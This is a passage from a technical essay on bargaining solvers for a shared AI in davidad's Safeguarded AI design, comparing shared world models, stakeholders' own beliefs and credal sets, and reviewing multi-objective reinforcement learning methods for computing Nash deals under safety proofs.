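In an invented example, two recommenders have $60,000 each. One values the first dollar given to a reactor project at 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $100,000. The other values a clinic in the same way, and neither cares about the other's favourite. Both also value a library, starting at 6 for the first dollar and falling steadily to zero at $60,000. If they take turns spending, each spends mostly on their own favourite, and the library gets about $13,000. Both would be better off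 if the library got $32,000, because a dollar that one of them gives to the library also benefits the other.

| | Reactor | Clinic | Library | Value to each recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $53,300 | $53,300 | $13,300 | 462 |
| Nash bargain | $44,000 | $44,000 | $32,000 | 484 |

(Value is in thousands of units.) Taking turns therefore produces a result that is not Pareto optimal by the recommenders' own values. This may not bother a donor who prefers bold projects to ones that everybody mildly approves of. It matters more for a shared AI, where the equivalent of the library could be a safety measure that every nation wants and each hopes another will pay for. davidad wrote only that the mechanism would be "a bit like" the S-process, so a solver could keep the S-process's curves and delegates but replace the last step with a search for efficient deals.

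### Starting with ordinary budgets

The roadmap by Turan and colleagues makes such a solver manageable to build by leaving out most of the architecture around it. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, planned to build simple versions for decisions that institutions already make, such as dividing a budget or running an electricity grid. In the comments on his original post, davidad had agreed that work should begin with worlds far simpler than ours. He also suggested there that forecasters predict what each action would lead to and a broader group decide what the results are worth.

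In the simplest version, the world model is a council of experts who write down what they expect each option to cause. Stakeholders may skip the forecasts and rate the decisions directly. They name the features they care about, and the program turns each one into a number. For fairness, the number could be the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The program displays several possible decisions on a line from worst to best, and each person moves sliders until the order looks right. The Nash solver then uses these ratings.

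A prototype of this kind could test whether people accept the solver's deals and whether they learn to exaggerate. It would be a weak test of the harder parts of the plan. When people rate decisions directly, their ratings again mix what they want with what they believe, and no party to a city budget can leave and build a dangerous competitor.

About two years after Kolly and Segerie published their post, one of them reviewed it and said his main concern was the complete lack of prototypes, which was also why he could not yet recommend designs of this kind to policymakers. He had hoped for a demonstration in a video game. He thought somebody should have built one by then if it was easy, and that people ought to know if it was hard. Much of the technical work had gone into the mathematics of the world model, which has to exist before a solver can calculate the value of any policy.

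## One shared world model or each stakeholder's own beliefs

The value a bargaining solver calculates for each policy depends on whose forecast it uses. davidad's two accounts of his design differ on this. In the 2022 post, he proposes one formal world model, with a record of where its reviewers "agree to disagree". In the answer on governance that Kolly and Segerie published four months later, he writes that the architecture would elicit "even differing world-models" from the stakeholders.

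Both descriptions could be true of the same system. Coastland and Highland could share one description of the pilot reactor but record different estimates of the chance that it works, 80% and 20%. Sharing would also cost less than building a complete world model for every stakeholder, and davidad expects a single one to be among humanity's largest science projects. But the solver would still need a rule for using the two estimates. It could replace them with a single shared number, use each nation's number to calculate that nation's utility, or apply the whole range from 20% to 80% to both.

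### One bet under three rules

Suppose an AI will divide one unit of a resource between two stakeholders, A and B, after it learns which of two states the world is in. Each stakeholder's utility is the square root of its share. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1. An equal split is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.707 to each of them in either state.

They can both do better by their own forecasts if A gets a larger share x in state 1 and B gets x in state 2. Each then expects

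0.9 × √x + 0.1 × √(1 − x).

This is highest when 0.9/√x = 0.1/√(1 − x), which gives x = 81/82. The favoured party gets almost everything, and the contract is worth √0.82, or about 0.906, to each. Critch's rule, which shifts priority to the better predictor, leads to the same contract if the starting weights are equal.

If the solver instead uses one shared model that gives each state a probability of one half, the same contract is worth 0.5 × √(81/82) + 0.5 × √(1/82) = 0.552 to each stakeholder, less than an equal split. No other shared probability would make both stakeholders better off than an equal split, because their utilities under the contract add up to 1.10 in either state, compared with 1.41 for the equal split.

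Under the last rule, the solver evaluates the contract at each stakeholder's worst case among all probabilities of state 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst case is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the contract is worth 0.199 to each stakeholder in that stakeholder's worst case.

| Share of the favoured party | Own beliefs | Shared 50:50 model | Range from 0.1 to 0.9, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal split) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
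| 75% | 0.829 | 0.683 | 0.537 |
| 98.8% (81/82) | 0.906 | 0.552 | 0.199 |

A solver that uses either the shared model or the range therefore refuses a bet that both stakeholders want. A good argument for refusing is that A and B together expect 1.81 from the contract by their own forecasts, but no division of one unit can give them more than 1.41 in total. But A and B may have thought hard about their forecasts, and overriding both of them requires a reason to think the solver's forecast is more accurate. The compromise in the middle row gives the stakeholders more than half of the improvement they expect from the full bet, and by the shared model each loses only 0.024.

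### How an AI can plan with a range of probabilities

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 is a simple credal set. In more complicated problems, each member of the set is a complete probability distribution over everything the model describes. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. davidad uses credal sets to combine ordinary risk, such as the roll of a die, with *Knightian uncertainty*, which nobody can justify putting a number on. His design relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and planning with these sets.

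Kolly and Segerie use share prices to explain the appeal of credal sets. A standard formula describes ordinary price movements fairly well, but nobody knows how likely an unprecedented kind of crash is. A credal set can include the crash without giving it a single probability. Modellers can also put two competing scientific theories into the set without deciding how likely each one is. The method still can't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of.

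An AI can use the set cautiously by calculating each policy's lowest expected utility over all the distributions, then choosing the policy with the highest result. The calculation is easy when the set is a range for one probability, because expected utility is linear in that probability, so the lowest value is always at one end of the range.

When several people are involved, a designer must also decide whose worst case counts. The pilot reactor shows why this matters. The table gives the Nash deal when the fallback is worth 25 to Coastland and 30 to Highland, with each deal valued by the probabilities the solver used.

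| Chance that the pilot works | Nash deal | Coastland | Highland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own beliefs: 80% and 20% | Test first 98%, medicine only 2% | 73.6 | 44.0 |
| Shared: 50% | Test first 68%, medicine only 32% | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| Range: 20% to 80%, each nation's worst case | Energy only 40%, medicine only 60% | 34.6 | 41.0 |

With the range, the solver never runs the test. It values test-first at 30 for Coastland, as if the pilot would probably fail, and at 24.4 for Highland, as if it would probably work, although both can't be true of the same reactor. Assuming the worst for each nation separately is harmless when the policy is a pure bet, but the pilot is also a useful experiment. At a 50% chance of success, test-first is worth 86.5 to the two nations together, and the deal that replaces it is worth 75.6.

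The solver could instead apply the worst case to the nations' total utility, so that both figures come from the same distribution. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* describes a society that decides this way. With equal weights, the AI would choose medicine-only because test-first has the lower worst case. Coastland would then refuse to sign. Neither version of the worst-case rule works well here, which suggests using it only for dangers.

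### What economists have proved about sets of beliefs

Economists have studied how a group's credal set should depend on its members' sets. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) let each person consider several distributions plausible. A person *unambiguously* prefers one policy to another if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution they consider plausible.

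Danan and colleagues consider a group that must follow every unambiguous preference all its members share. They prove that if the members' wants differ enough, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the group may use only probability distributions that every member with a positive weight considers plausible.

In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under a climate policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. The European Commission may then use only probabilities in the overlap, from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. A member with a single exact estimate either has no weight or imposes that estimate on everyone. When all the members have exact and different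 estimates, one of them is a dictator, as in the older theorems.

A weaker requirement avoids this problem by making the group follow a shared preference only if its members also have the same tastes over all the outcomes involved. They would keep such a preference even if they pooled their beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) restates the result that the group's distributions must then lie in the convex hull of its members' sets, which contains all their distributions and every weighted average of them. The Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%, even if the French range were 10% to 30%. This requirement doesn't oblige an AI to accept the bet between A and B, because they want opposite things in each state.

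The stronger requirement has a useful consequence for bargaining. Danan and colleagues cite Rigotti and Shannon's finding that when people with overlapping beliefs divide a fixed total, the Pareto-optimal contracts are exactly those in which nobody's share depends on the state. Suppose A considers any probability from 40% to 90% plausible for state 1, and B considers any from 10% to 60% plausible. Both ranges include 50%, and at that probability no bet can benefit both, so no bet meets the requirement.

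Suppose A's range is 60% to 95% and B's is 5% to 40%, so the ranges don't overlap. The best symmetric contract, judged by each stakeholder's own worst case, gives the favoured party 9/13 of the unit, or about 69%. It is worth at least 0.721 to each by their own beliefs and 0.693 under a shared 50:50 model. A designer who wants to use the stakeholders' own beliefs could therefore ask for ranges instead of single numbers. The stakeholders would then make smaller bets, based only on what they still believe after allowing for their own mistakes.

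A shared set of distributions doesn't prevent bets by itself, because the result also depends on how the AI uses the set. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians both accept any probability from 20% to 80% for a state of the world. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and would give Bob the reverse. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. Yet their payoffs from the reform add up to −40 in both states. If the solver let each stakeholder use the most favourable distribution in a shared set, A and B would make their original bet again.

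### Control of the shared model as bargaining power

When every policy's value comes from one model, whoever writes the model can influence the bargain without changing anyone's recorded wishes, and this can be hard to spot. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance that the pilot will work, but Coastland's experts persuade the reviewers to enter 30%. Test-first now appears to be worth 37.5 to Coastland instead of 52.5. To give Coastland a reasonable gain, the Nash solver raises the probability of test-first from 68% to 94%. At the correct 50%, the new deal is worth 50.6 to Coastland, up from 41.4 under the original deal, and 35.4 to Highland, down from 42.4.

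Coastland gains by making its preferred policy look worse than it is, while Highland would gain if the model made that policy look better than it is. If the model gave the pilot an 80% chance, the solver would run test-first only 48% of the time, and the deal would actually be worth 34.7 to Coastland and 47.5 to Highland. Coastland sincerely believes the 80% figure, so Highland could gain simply by accepting it.

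The direction also depends on the bargaining rule. If the AI maximised an equally weighted sum, an entry of 30% would make it switch to medicine-only, the worst result for Coastland. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a nation will always be optimistic about its favourite project. They would have to run the solver with several values of each disputed number and check who benefits.

A credal set makes it less important to agree on one number but gives power to anyone who can add or remove distributions. If the range for the pilot is 40% to 60%, a solver that uses each nation's worst case still runs test-first about 64% of the time. Adding one model that puts the chance at 20% reduces this to zero, so this rule rewards stakeholders for proposing alarming models. The rule that allows only beliefs everyone shares gives power to stakeholders who can remove distributions, which rewards them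 for claiming more certainty than they have. If the British government claimed to be certain that the chance of 4°C of warming was exactly 50%, the Commission would have to use 50%.

A convex hull leaves modellers a lot of freedom because the group may use any part of it. In another example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Ann and Bob both gain 30 if a reform goes well and lose 70 if it goes badly, so the reform is worthwhile if its chance of going well is above 70%. Ann puts the chance between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. But the group could approve the reform by adopting only the 80% belief, which lies in the convex hull. The paper proposes a condition that prevents this. For every pairing of one of Ann's beliefs with one of Bob's, the group must keep at least one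 belief that is a weighted average of the two. Any average of 60% and 30% is below 70%, so the group must keep a belief under which the reform is not worthwhile. This would be a sensible rule for a shared AI because it stops modellers from dropping inconvenient possibilities.

Human review is the main protection in davidad's design. He points out that at least three people have reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. This shows that people can review something of this size, but Google's programmers all work for the same company, while the reviewers of a shared world model would work for rival governments. Few of these reviewers may understand what they are reviewing. Kolly and Segerie report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the inventors of the theory of infra-Bayesianism, that only three people in the world fully understood it. Better software could help, but until it exists,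 a government without such experts would have to rely on someone else's.

Using each stakeholder's own beliefs avoids a dispute over one shared forecast. A nation can still misreport its own forecast, as in the earlier example of divided computing time, but it can't directly change how the solver calculates the other nation's interests.

### What a safety proof covers

Suppose a plan will flood A's territory in state 2 and B's in state 1, and each stakeholder puts its own risk at 10%. If each is willing to accept that risk in return for some benefit, a solver that uses their own beliefs may approve the plan, even though one of them is certain to be flooded. If the safety requirement is that nobody is flooded, the plan fails whatever shared probabilities the solver uses.

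The strongest reason to use a shared model for safety is that a safety proof doesn't reassure stakeholders who reject the model behind it. In davidad's design, a proof that the risk of harm is below some limit is only as good as the model it uses. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for his later research programme, requires teams of people to audit the models because the certificates treat them as "ground truth". If Coastland's model puts the risk of a reactor accident at 0.2% and Highland's puts it at 3%, a proof that uses Coastland's model and a 1% limit gives Highland no reason to feel safe.

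Requiring a proof that holds in both models is the natural answer, but it would let either nation block a policy by submitting an alarming model. This may be acceptable for catastrophic risks if a nation must support its model with evidence, but it would make ordinary projects too easy to veto.

How the designers combine the models also matters. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail in turn. In Coastland's model, the first has a 10% chance of failing and the second 0.1%. In Highland's model, these figures are reversed. The risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 in each model, and in any average of the two complete models. But Kolly and Segerie describe a world model that assigns a set of distributions to each step separately. If the chance of failure can be as high as 10% at each step, the worst-case risk of disaster is 1 in 100. Combining the nations' models step by step therefore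 produces a much stricter safety test, based on a scenario that neither nation believes.

A comment beneath davidad's post restates the aim of the plan as a proof that a policy is safe "across all of those models simultaneously". The hope is that any hidden danger in a policy will be visible in at least one model in the set, so that the proof fails. But if the set is too large, no useful policy will pass, because almost anything can go wrong in some possible world. The commenter thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay in finding a set large enough to expose hidden dangers but small enough for useful policies to pass, and that a small worked example should be possible if the idea is sound. According to the comment, davidad agreed and already had such an example on his list of things to demonstrate.

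Opposed interests make the balance harder to find, because each stakeholder can argue for a larger or smaller set depending on which policies it wants to block. Stakeholders should therefore agree on what belongs in the set before they know which policies are under consideration.

### What new evidence should change

The three rules also respond differently to evidence. Suppose A and B's AI receives a signal that is twice as likely in state 1 as in state 2, and everyone accepts those odds. A shared model that starts at 50:50 gives state 1 a probability of 67% after one such signal and 97% after five. The stakeholders' priorities stay equal, so the AI still divides the unit equally.

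If the AI uses each stakeholder's own beliefs, the same five signals make A's priority about seven times B's. If the AI divided the unit then, A would get 98% of it. Both stakeholders have seen the same signals, and even B now gives state 1 a probability of 78%. A gains only because it gave these signals a higher probability beforehand than B did.

A credal set changes slowly at first. If the AI updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, one signal moves the range from 10–90% to 18–95%. Five signals move it to 78–99.7%, and ten to 99.1–99.99%. The AI could also drop distributions that have predicted very badly. That would resemble the shift in Critch's theorem, except that it would take influence away from a bad model without taking any from the person who proposed it.

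Evidence should therefore change the model if the stakeholders share one, and both the beliefs and the weights if each stakeholder has its own beliefs. Other combinations work badly. With a shared 50:50 model and moving weights, the AI would settle the bet between A and B even though the bet is worth only 0.552 under that model and an equal split is worth 0.707. With separate beliefs and fixed weights, the AI would refuse bets that both stakeholders want, without a shared forecast to justify the refusal.

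A shared model raises another problem if the stakeholders can bargain again whenever it changes. Suppose a new measurement raises the pilot's chance of working from 50% to 67%. A fresh Nash bargain would lower the probability of test-first from 68% to 55%. Under the updated model, Coastland would get 44.0 from the new deal and 49.9 from the old one, while Highland would get 42.7 from the new deal and 38.8 from the old one. Coastland would therefore want the measurement to appear just after the nations sign, and Highland would want it to appear just before. An agreement should specify when the parties must disclose evidence and whether a new model reopens the bargain.

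Evidence can also show that the whole model is wrong, not just one of its numbers. Dalrymple proposes monitoring whether incoming data fit the mathematical model, especially the assumptions behind a safety proof. If they don't fit, the proof may no longer apply to the real world. The AI should then stop or switch to a more cautious policy, whatever the stakeholders' weights, because the bargain was based on the same faulty model.

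### When each choice makes sense

A shared model works best when the evidence is public and the parties can test their disagreements. Danan and colleagues note that people's differing beliefs may still overlap if each person has seen a different part of a consistent body of evidence, or if they all start from the same baseline model and don't fully trust it. Coastland and Highland's dispute over the pilot could be like this. If their engineers exchanged data and both nations then accepted 50% as plausible, the solver could use that figure, and neither nation would lose much that it had reason to expect.

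The case for using each stakeholder's own beliefs is stronger when no available evidence could resolve the dispute and the stakes are modest. For example, two companies that share an AI might disagree about next year's demand for their products and let the AI settle a bet small enough that losing would ruin neither of them.

The case for the shared set is stronger when a decision is irreversible. The loser of A and B's full bet ends up with 1/82 of the unit, and if the division is permanent, the loser can't recover by forecasting better next time. People born after the contract was signed would also bear the loss. In cases like this, it seems wrong to let two governments' confidence in opposite forecasts decide the outcome.

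A shared model is hardest to use when the parties are free to refuse the deal, because a government will use its own probabilities to decide whether to sign, not the solver's. Suppose that without a deal A and B will race to build their own AI systems. A has the advantage in state 1 and B in state 2, and each thinks the state that favors it is likely enough to give it a 0.9 chance of winning. The race wastes a fifth of the unit, the winner takes the rest and the loser gets nothing, so each values the race at 0.9 × √0.8 = 0.805. The shared 50:50 model values it at only 0.447, so a solver that uses the model for everything will offer an equal split and predict that both will accept. Both will refuse, because an equal split is worth 0.707 to each of them, less than the 0.805 they expect from racing.

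Each party values the contract that gives the favoured party 75% at 0.829 by its own beliefs, so both would sign it. The party that turns out to be wrong would still get a quarter of the unit, whereas losing the race would have left it with nothing. A designer could therefore use a shared credal set to rule out dangerous policies, use the stakeholders' own beliefs to check that each will join, and allow only as much betting as is needed for them to sign.

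## Finding the bargained policy by multi-objective reinforcement learning

Coastland and Highland could bargain over four policies because someone had already listed them in a table. A real solver has no such list. A machine with 100 possible states and 4 actions in each has 4^100 policies, or about 10^60, even if it never randomises. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) rule out ranking every policy because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

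The solver can work without a list. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a convex set, and if a stakeholder's utility is a sum of rewards earned along the way, its expected value is a weighted sum of the frequencies. Ordinary optimisation software can search this set directly when the model is small, but for a large model the solver has to train policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* uses several reward functions at once, here one for each stakeholder.

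### One search in full

Maximising the product of the stakeholders' gains is the same as maximising the sum of the gains' logarithms. A small increase in a gain g raises its logarithm at the rate 1/g, so the solver can approach the Nash deal step by step, with weights based on the current gains:

1. Start with a policy that leaves every stakeholder above its fallback.
2. Estimate each stakeholder's gain under the current mixture of policies.
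3. Set each stakeholder's weight to one divided by that gain.
4. Train an ordinary policy to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards.
5. Add the new policy to the mixture and return to step 2.

This is a form of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimising over a convex set. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) uses the same kind of loop for a different goal and notes that each round is a classical reinforcement learning problem. If the stakeholders keep their own beliefs, step 4 becomes the problem in Critch's theorem, and the trained policy shifts priority among them as evidence arrives.

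In the simplest version, every trained policy has an equal share of the mixture, and the machine draws one before it starts. The table shows this version for Coastland and Highland, whose fallbacks are 25 and 30, when the pilot has a 50% chance of working. Test-first gives gains of (27.5, 4), medicine-only (−7, 30) and energy-only (35, −18). In this example, "training" means picking the policy with the highest weighted score.

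| Share of medicine-only (the rest is test-first) | Gains | Weights | Next policy | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 and 4 | 0.036 and 0.250 | Medicine only | 7.25 |
| 1/2 | 10.3 and 17 | 0.098 and 0.059 | Test first | 2.92 |
| 1/3 | 16 and 12.7 | 0.063 and 0.079 | Test first | 2.03 |
| 1/4 | 18.9 and 10.5 | 0.053 and 0.095 | Medicine only | 2.49 |
| 2/5 | 13.7 and 14.4 | 0.073 and 0.069 | Test first | 2.29 |

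The share of medicine-only swings around 32%, its share in the Nash deal, but the swings shrink, and after 100 policies the share is within about one percentage point of that figure. A solver that calculates the best share for each new policy would find the exact deal in one round, because the deal mixes only two policies.

The last column shows when to stop. Every mixture scores exactly 2 under its own weights, because each of the two nations' gains is multiplied by its own reciprocal, which gives 1. At the Nash deal, no policy scores above 2. If the best policy scores 2.03, the sum of the logarithms can rise by at most about 0.03, so the product of gains is already within 4% of the maximum. With ten stakeholders, a mixture would score 10 under its own weights.

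Step 1 matters because a gain of zero or less has no logarithm. If the first round had replaced test-first with medicine-only instead of mixing them, Coastland would have dropped below its fallback and the search would have failed. When no starting policy is obvious, the solver can first search for the mixture with the largest minimum gain. If that gain is negative, every mixture leaves at least one party below its fallback, so no deal is possible.

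### Why the search needs mixtures

The search converges because the achievable gains form a convex set and each extra unit of gain adds less to the logarithm than the one before. So if no small step towards any policy improves the deal, no better deal exists. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) states the usual guarantee for smooth problems of this kind, that the error is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) guarantees faster convergence, under stronger conditions, for a version that recalculates all the shares in every round. Such guarantees become weak when a stakeholder gains little over its fallback, because logarithms change steeply near zero.

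Without mixtures, the search can miss the best policy. In the earlier example with policies worth (10, 2), (4, 8) and (6, 5), the third has the largest product of gains, 16, compared with 8 for the first and 14 for the second. But it does not maximize any weighted sum, so step 4 would never find it.

Mixtures have their own problem, which Sengupta, Liu and colleagues call error cancellation in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026). They used a similar loop in a simulated warehouse, where the machine decides which storage boxes to empty into others and whether people or robots do the work. Its objective is to maximize the number of boxes emptied per hour, subject to four constraints, such as a limit on the work sent to people. When a trained policy breaks a constraint, the weight on that constraint rises.

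The theory guarantees only that the mixture satisfies the constraints on average. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a machine that should stay in a safe area between two dangerous ones. A mixture that always strays either left or right can have a safe average position without the machine ever being in the safe area. In their simulations, though, training regularly produced single policies that met all four constraints. One of them emptied 20.5 boxes an hour, compared with 9.2 for random decisions. A policy trained without constraints emptied 61.8 but far exceeded the limit on human work. They also propose a version of the loop in which doing better than a constraint requires in one place does not offset breaking it elsewhere.

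### Multiplying before or after averaging

Nash's rule multiplies *expected* gains. A programmer might instead multiply the gains in each possible course of events and then average the products, which can select a different policy. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two users. One policy tosses a coin and gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser nothing. Another always gives each user slightly less than half, say 0.45.

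| | Coin toss | 0.45 each |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the expected rewards | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 |
| Expected product of the rewards | 0 | 0.2025 |

Fan and colleagues prefer the expected product (strictly, its square root when there are two users), because they don't want to call a policy fair if it treats someone badly every time it runs. This answers the complaint that a Nash lottery leaves one side with the bad draw. But both users expect more from the coin toss, so the expected product picks a policy that is not Pareto optimal by their own expected utilities, which is a serious fault in a bargaining solver. Stakeholders who dislike unequal results can include that dislike in their utility functions, and the solver can still multiply the expected gains.

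The second rule is also much harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, given a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to its best policy in general, even when the effect of each action is known exactly. In their proof, each state stands for an indivisible item that the machine must give to one user, and dividing such items to maximise the product is a known hard problem. The machine also has to keep track of what each user has already received, as when an assistant that buys a household's dessert needs a record of whose favourite it bought last week. By contrast, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy for the product of expected rewards when the model is small enough to write out in full.

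### Mapping the frontier or going straight to the deal

The 2024 funding call for Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme asks for ways to explore the Pareto frontier and find the bargained policy "in a reasonable number of iterations". One method it cites, from 2019, trains a single "meta-policy" and adapts it to different preferences. *C-MORL* (2024) criticises the reliance on one starting policy. It trains several, looks for sparse areas of the frontier, and uses constrained training to extend the policies next to them.

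A map of the frontier lets the stakeholders look at the alternatives before they bargain, as in the two-stage solver of Turan and colleagues. But the computing needed grows quickly with the number of stakeholders. A solver that tries every set of weights in steps of 10% needs 11 training runs for two stakeholders, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. If each run takes a quarter of an hour, 92,378 runs take more than two and a half years on one machine.

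Training one network that takes the weights as an input avoids a separate run for each set of weights. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a fairness rule that ranks users from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off. They report fairer results than earlier methods in three test domains, and prove that policies that randomise or use past rewards can be fairer than those that don't. But their rule compares users' levels of utility, so it needs a common scale, which Nash's rule does not. The network also needs examples of many trade-offs. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor coverage of an exponentially growing space of objectives among the main difficulties of learning from a fixed dataset.

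*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) finds a policy without first building the map. Its program learns only from records of past behaviour, with no new trials, and adjusts the weights during the same training run to maximise the Nash product. Each additional objective adds only one number to learn. In a test on a small grid of four rooms with three goals, the program learned from 300 random runs. The resulting policy had a total reward about 5% lower than a policy that maximised the total, but its Nash product was about 700 times as large because it visited all three goals almost equally. The method also produced balanced behaviour with eight goals.

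Kim and colleagues then tested FairDICE on data from *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023), which recorded 1.8 million demonstrations in six simulated robot environments. Five of these have two objectives, such as speed and saving energy, and one has three. Kim and colleagues compared FairDICE with three methods that need the weights in advance, trying 30 sets of weights for two objectives and 50 for three. In the two-objective tasks, FairDICE's product was about as large as or larger than the best product these methods achieved with any of the weights tried. Training one policy took 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

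These results suggest that computing a Nash policy takes little computation once the rewards and the data exist. We can infer little from them about a solver for governments, because governments, unlike measures such as a robot's speed and energy use, can refuse a deal or misreport what they want. The experiments also have no disagreement point. Kim and colleagues multiply the rewards rather than the gains over such a point, and in the robot data a reward of zero means the worst value on record.

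Moving the zero point of a reward scale can change the Nash policy. In their simplest example, one action gives two objectives rewards of (1, 4) and another gives (3, 1), and the Nash policy takes the first action 58% of the time. Adding 10 to both of the first objective's rewards would leave its ranking of the actions unchanged, but the Nash policy would then always take the first action, which gives that objective the smaller reward. A bargaining solver must therefore subtract each stakeholder's actual fallback payoff before multiplying the payoffs together.

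Once the solver has selected a deal, it doesn't have to find the policy by maximising. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, which the funding call also cites, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the machine a target for the expected value of each criterion. Their algorithm keeps the remaining targets achievable at every step, and when several actions would do that, it can choose the one that looks safest. For the two nations, the target could be the Nash deal of 41.4 and 42.4. But that deal lies on the frontier, where few policies can reach it. Stakeholders who want the machine to have a choice of safer actions would have to accept a little less, perhaps 40 and 41.

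### Merging "reach this, avoid that"

Many wishes in a design like davidad's are requirements to reach some result and avoid some harm. The funding call also asks how to merge such requirements into one score for a whole course of events, and cites Leahy, Mann and Serlin's *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They train a separate value function for each requirement, which estimates how well the machine would do if it ended up in each possible place. To satisfy two requirements together, the machine uses the smaller of the two values for each place, and to satisfy either one, it uses the larger.

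Suppose the north scores 9 on Coastland's requirement and −4 on Highland's, the middle scores 6 and 5, and the south scores −5 and 8. The lower scores for the three regions are −4, 5 and −5, so a machine that must meet both requirements goes to the middle. It can make this choice without further training.

Penalties for harms along the way grow by a fixed multiple with each level of seriousness. If an ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the multiple is 50, the penalty is 5 for a step through an unwanted area and 250 for a step through an area that a requirement expressly forbids. The machine will then take a detour of up to about 50 ordinary steps to avoid one step through an unwanted area. Leahy and colleagues demonstrated the method in two grid worlds and a physics simulation, but found that the penalties made training less likely to settle on a good policy.

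Taking the smaller value suits safety requirements that must all hold, because a good score on one can't make up for a failure on another. It is a poor substitute for bargaining over ordinary wishes, because the choice can change when one party rescales its scores. If two places score (6, 5) and (8, 4), with Highland's score listed second, the first place has the larger minimum, but the second does if Highland doubles its numbers. The second place has the larger product of scores in both cases.

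The smaller value can also overestimate the chance of meeting both requirements when actions have uncertain results. If each of two requirements holds with probability 0.5, the smaller probability is 0.5, even if the two never hold together. The proofs by Leahy and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible result and that training has found the best policy for each requirement. If results are uncertain, a solver would have to calculate the probability that all the requirements hold at once.

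### How errors move the deal

A mistake in a preference model changes the gains, so the solver finds the wrong deal however accurately it optimizes. Weights are most sensitive to these mistakes for stakeholders who are barely better off than their fallback. Under test-first alone, Highland's estimated gain is 4. If that estimate could be off by 2 in either direction, Highland's weight could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.5.

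Poor training can also shift the deal. Suppose medicine is harder to learn than energy, and the best medical policy the solver can train is worth 54 to Highland instead of 60. The solver then reduces medicine's share from 32% to 30%. Highland ends up with 40.0 instead of 42.4, while Coastland rises from 41.4 to 42.2. Stakeholders should check how much effort went into training for each of their goals, since the solver can't distinguish a neglected goal from one that can't be achieved.

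Old data can also favour one side. A program that learns only from records can't safely evaluate behaviour that the records don't contain, so FairDICE penalises policies that depart from them. In the example with two actions, Kim and colleagues suppose that the first action makes up 70% of the data. With the penalty, the Nash policy chooses that action 66% of the time instead of 58%. The first objective's expected reward falls from 1.83 to 1.68 and the second's rises from 2.75 to 2.98, although nobody's wishes have changed. If the records came from institutions that had long favoured Coastland, the new bargain would keep some of that bias.

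### What a proof about the chosen policy covers

In Dalrymple's programme, a policy must come with a verifiable guarantee that it meets the safety specifications in a formal world model. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the solver found the policy, so a badly trained policy can still pass if it is safe. An unsafe policy should fail even if every stakeholder likes it.

For a mixture, the proof has to cover each policy separately. Suppose the limit on the risk of a serious accident is 1%, and the risk is 0.2% under test-first and 2.5% under medicine-only. The Nash lottery has an average risk of 0.94%, which is within the limit. But the machine draws one policy and keeps to it, so in about a third of cases it would follow medicine-only, which has two and a half times the permitted risk.

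If the designers require each policy to pass, medicine-only is ruled out, and the best remaining deal is test-first alone. Highland's value drops from 42.4 to 34, while Coastland's rises from 41.4 to 52.5. The stakeholders should therefore apply the safety limits before they bargain, because a late failure could otherwise cancel most of what one of them had negotiated.

A safety proof doesn't show that the deal is fair or efficient. To prove that a policy is close to the Nash deal, the solver must show that no other policy scores much above the number of stakeholders under the final weights. This must hold for all 10^60 policies, so failing to train a better one doesn't prove it. For a small model, optimisation software can calculate a reliable upper limit on the score. For a large one, stakeholders may have a proof that the policy is safe but only search results as evidence that they could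 not have got a better deal. Even complete proofs of safety and closeness to the Nash deal would assume that the recorded preferences are correct, so they could not show that Highland's record misstates its wishes.

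## Bargaining in the Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

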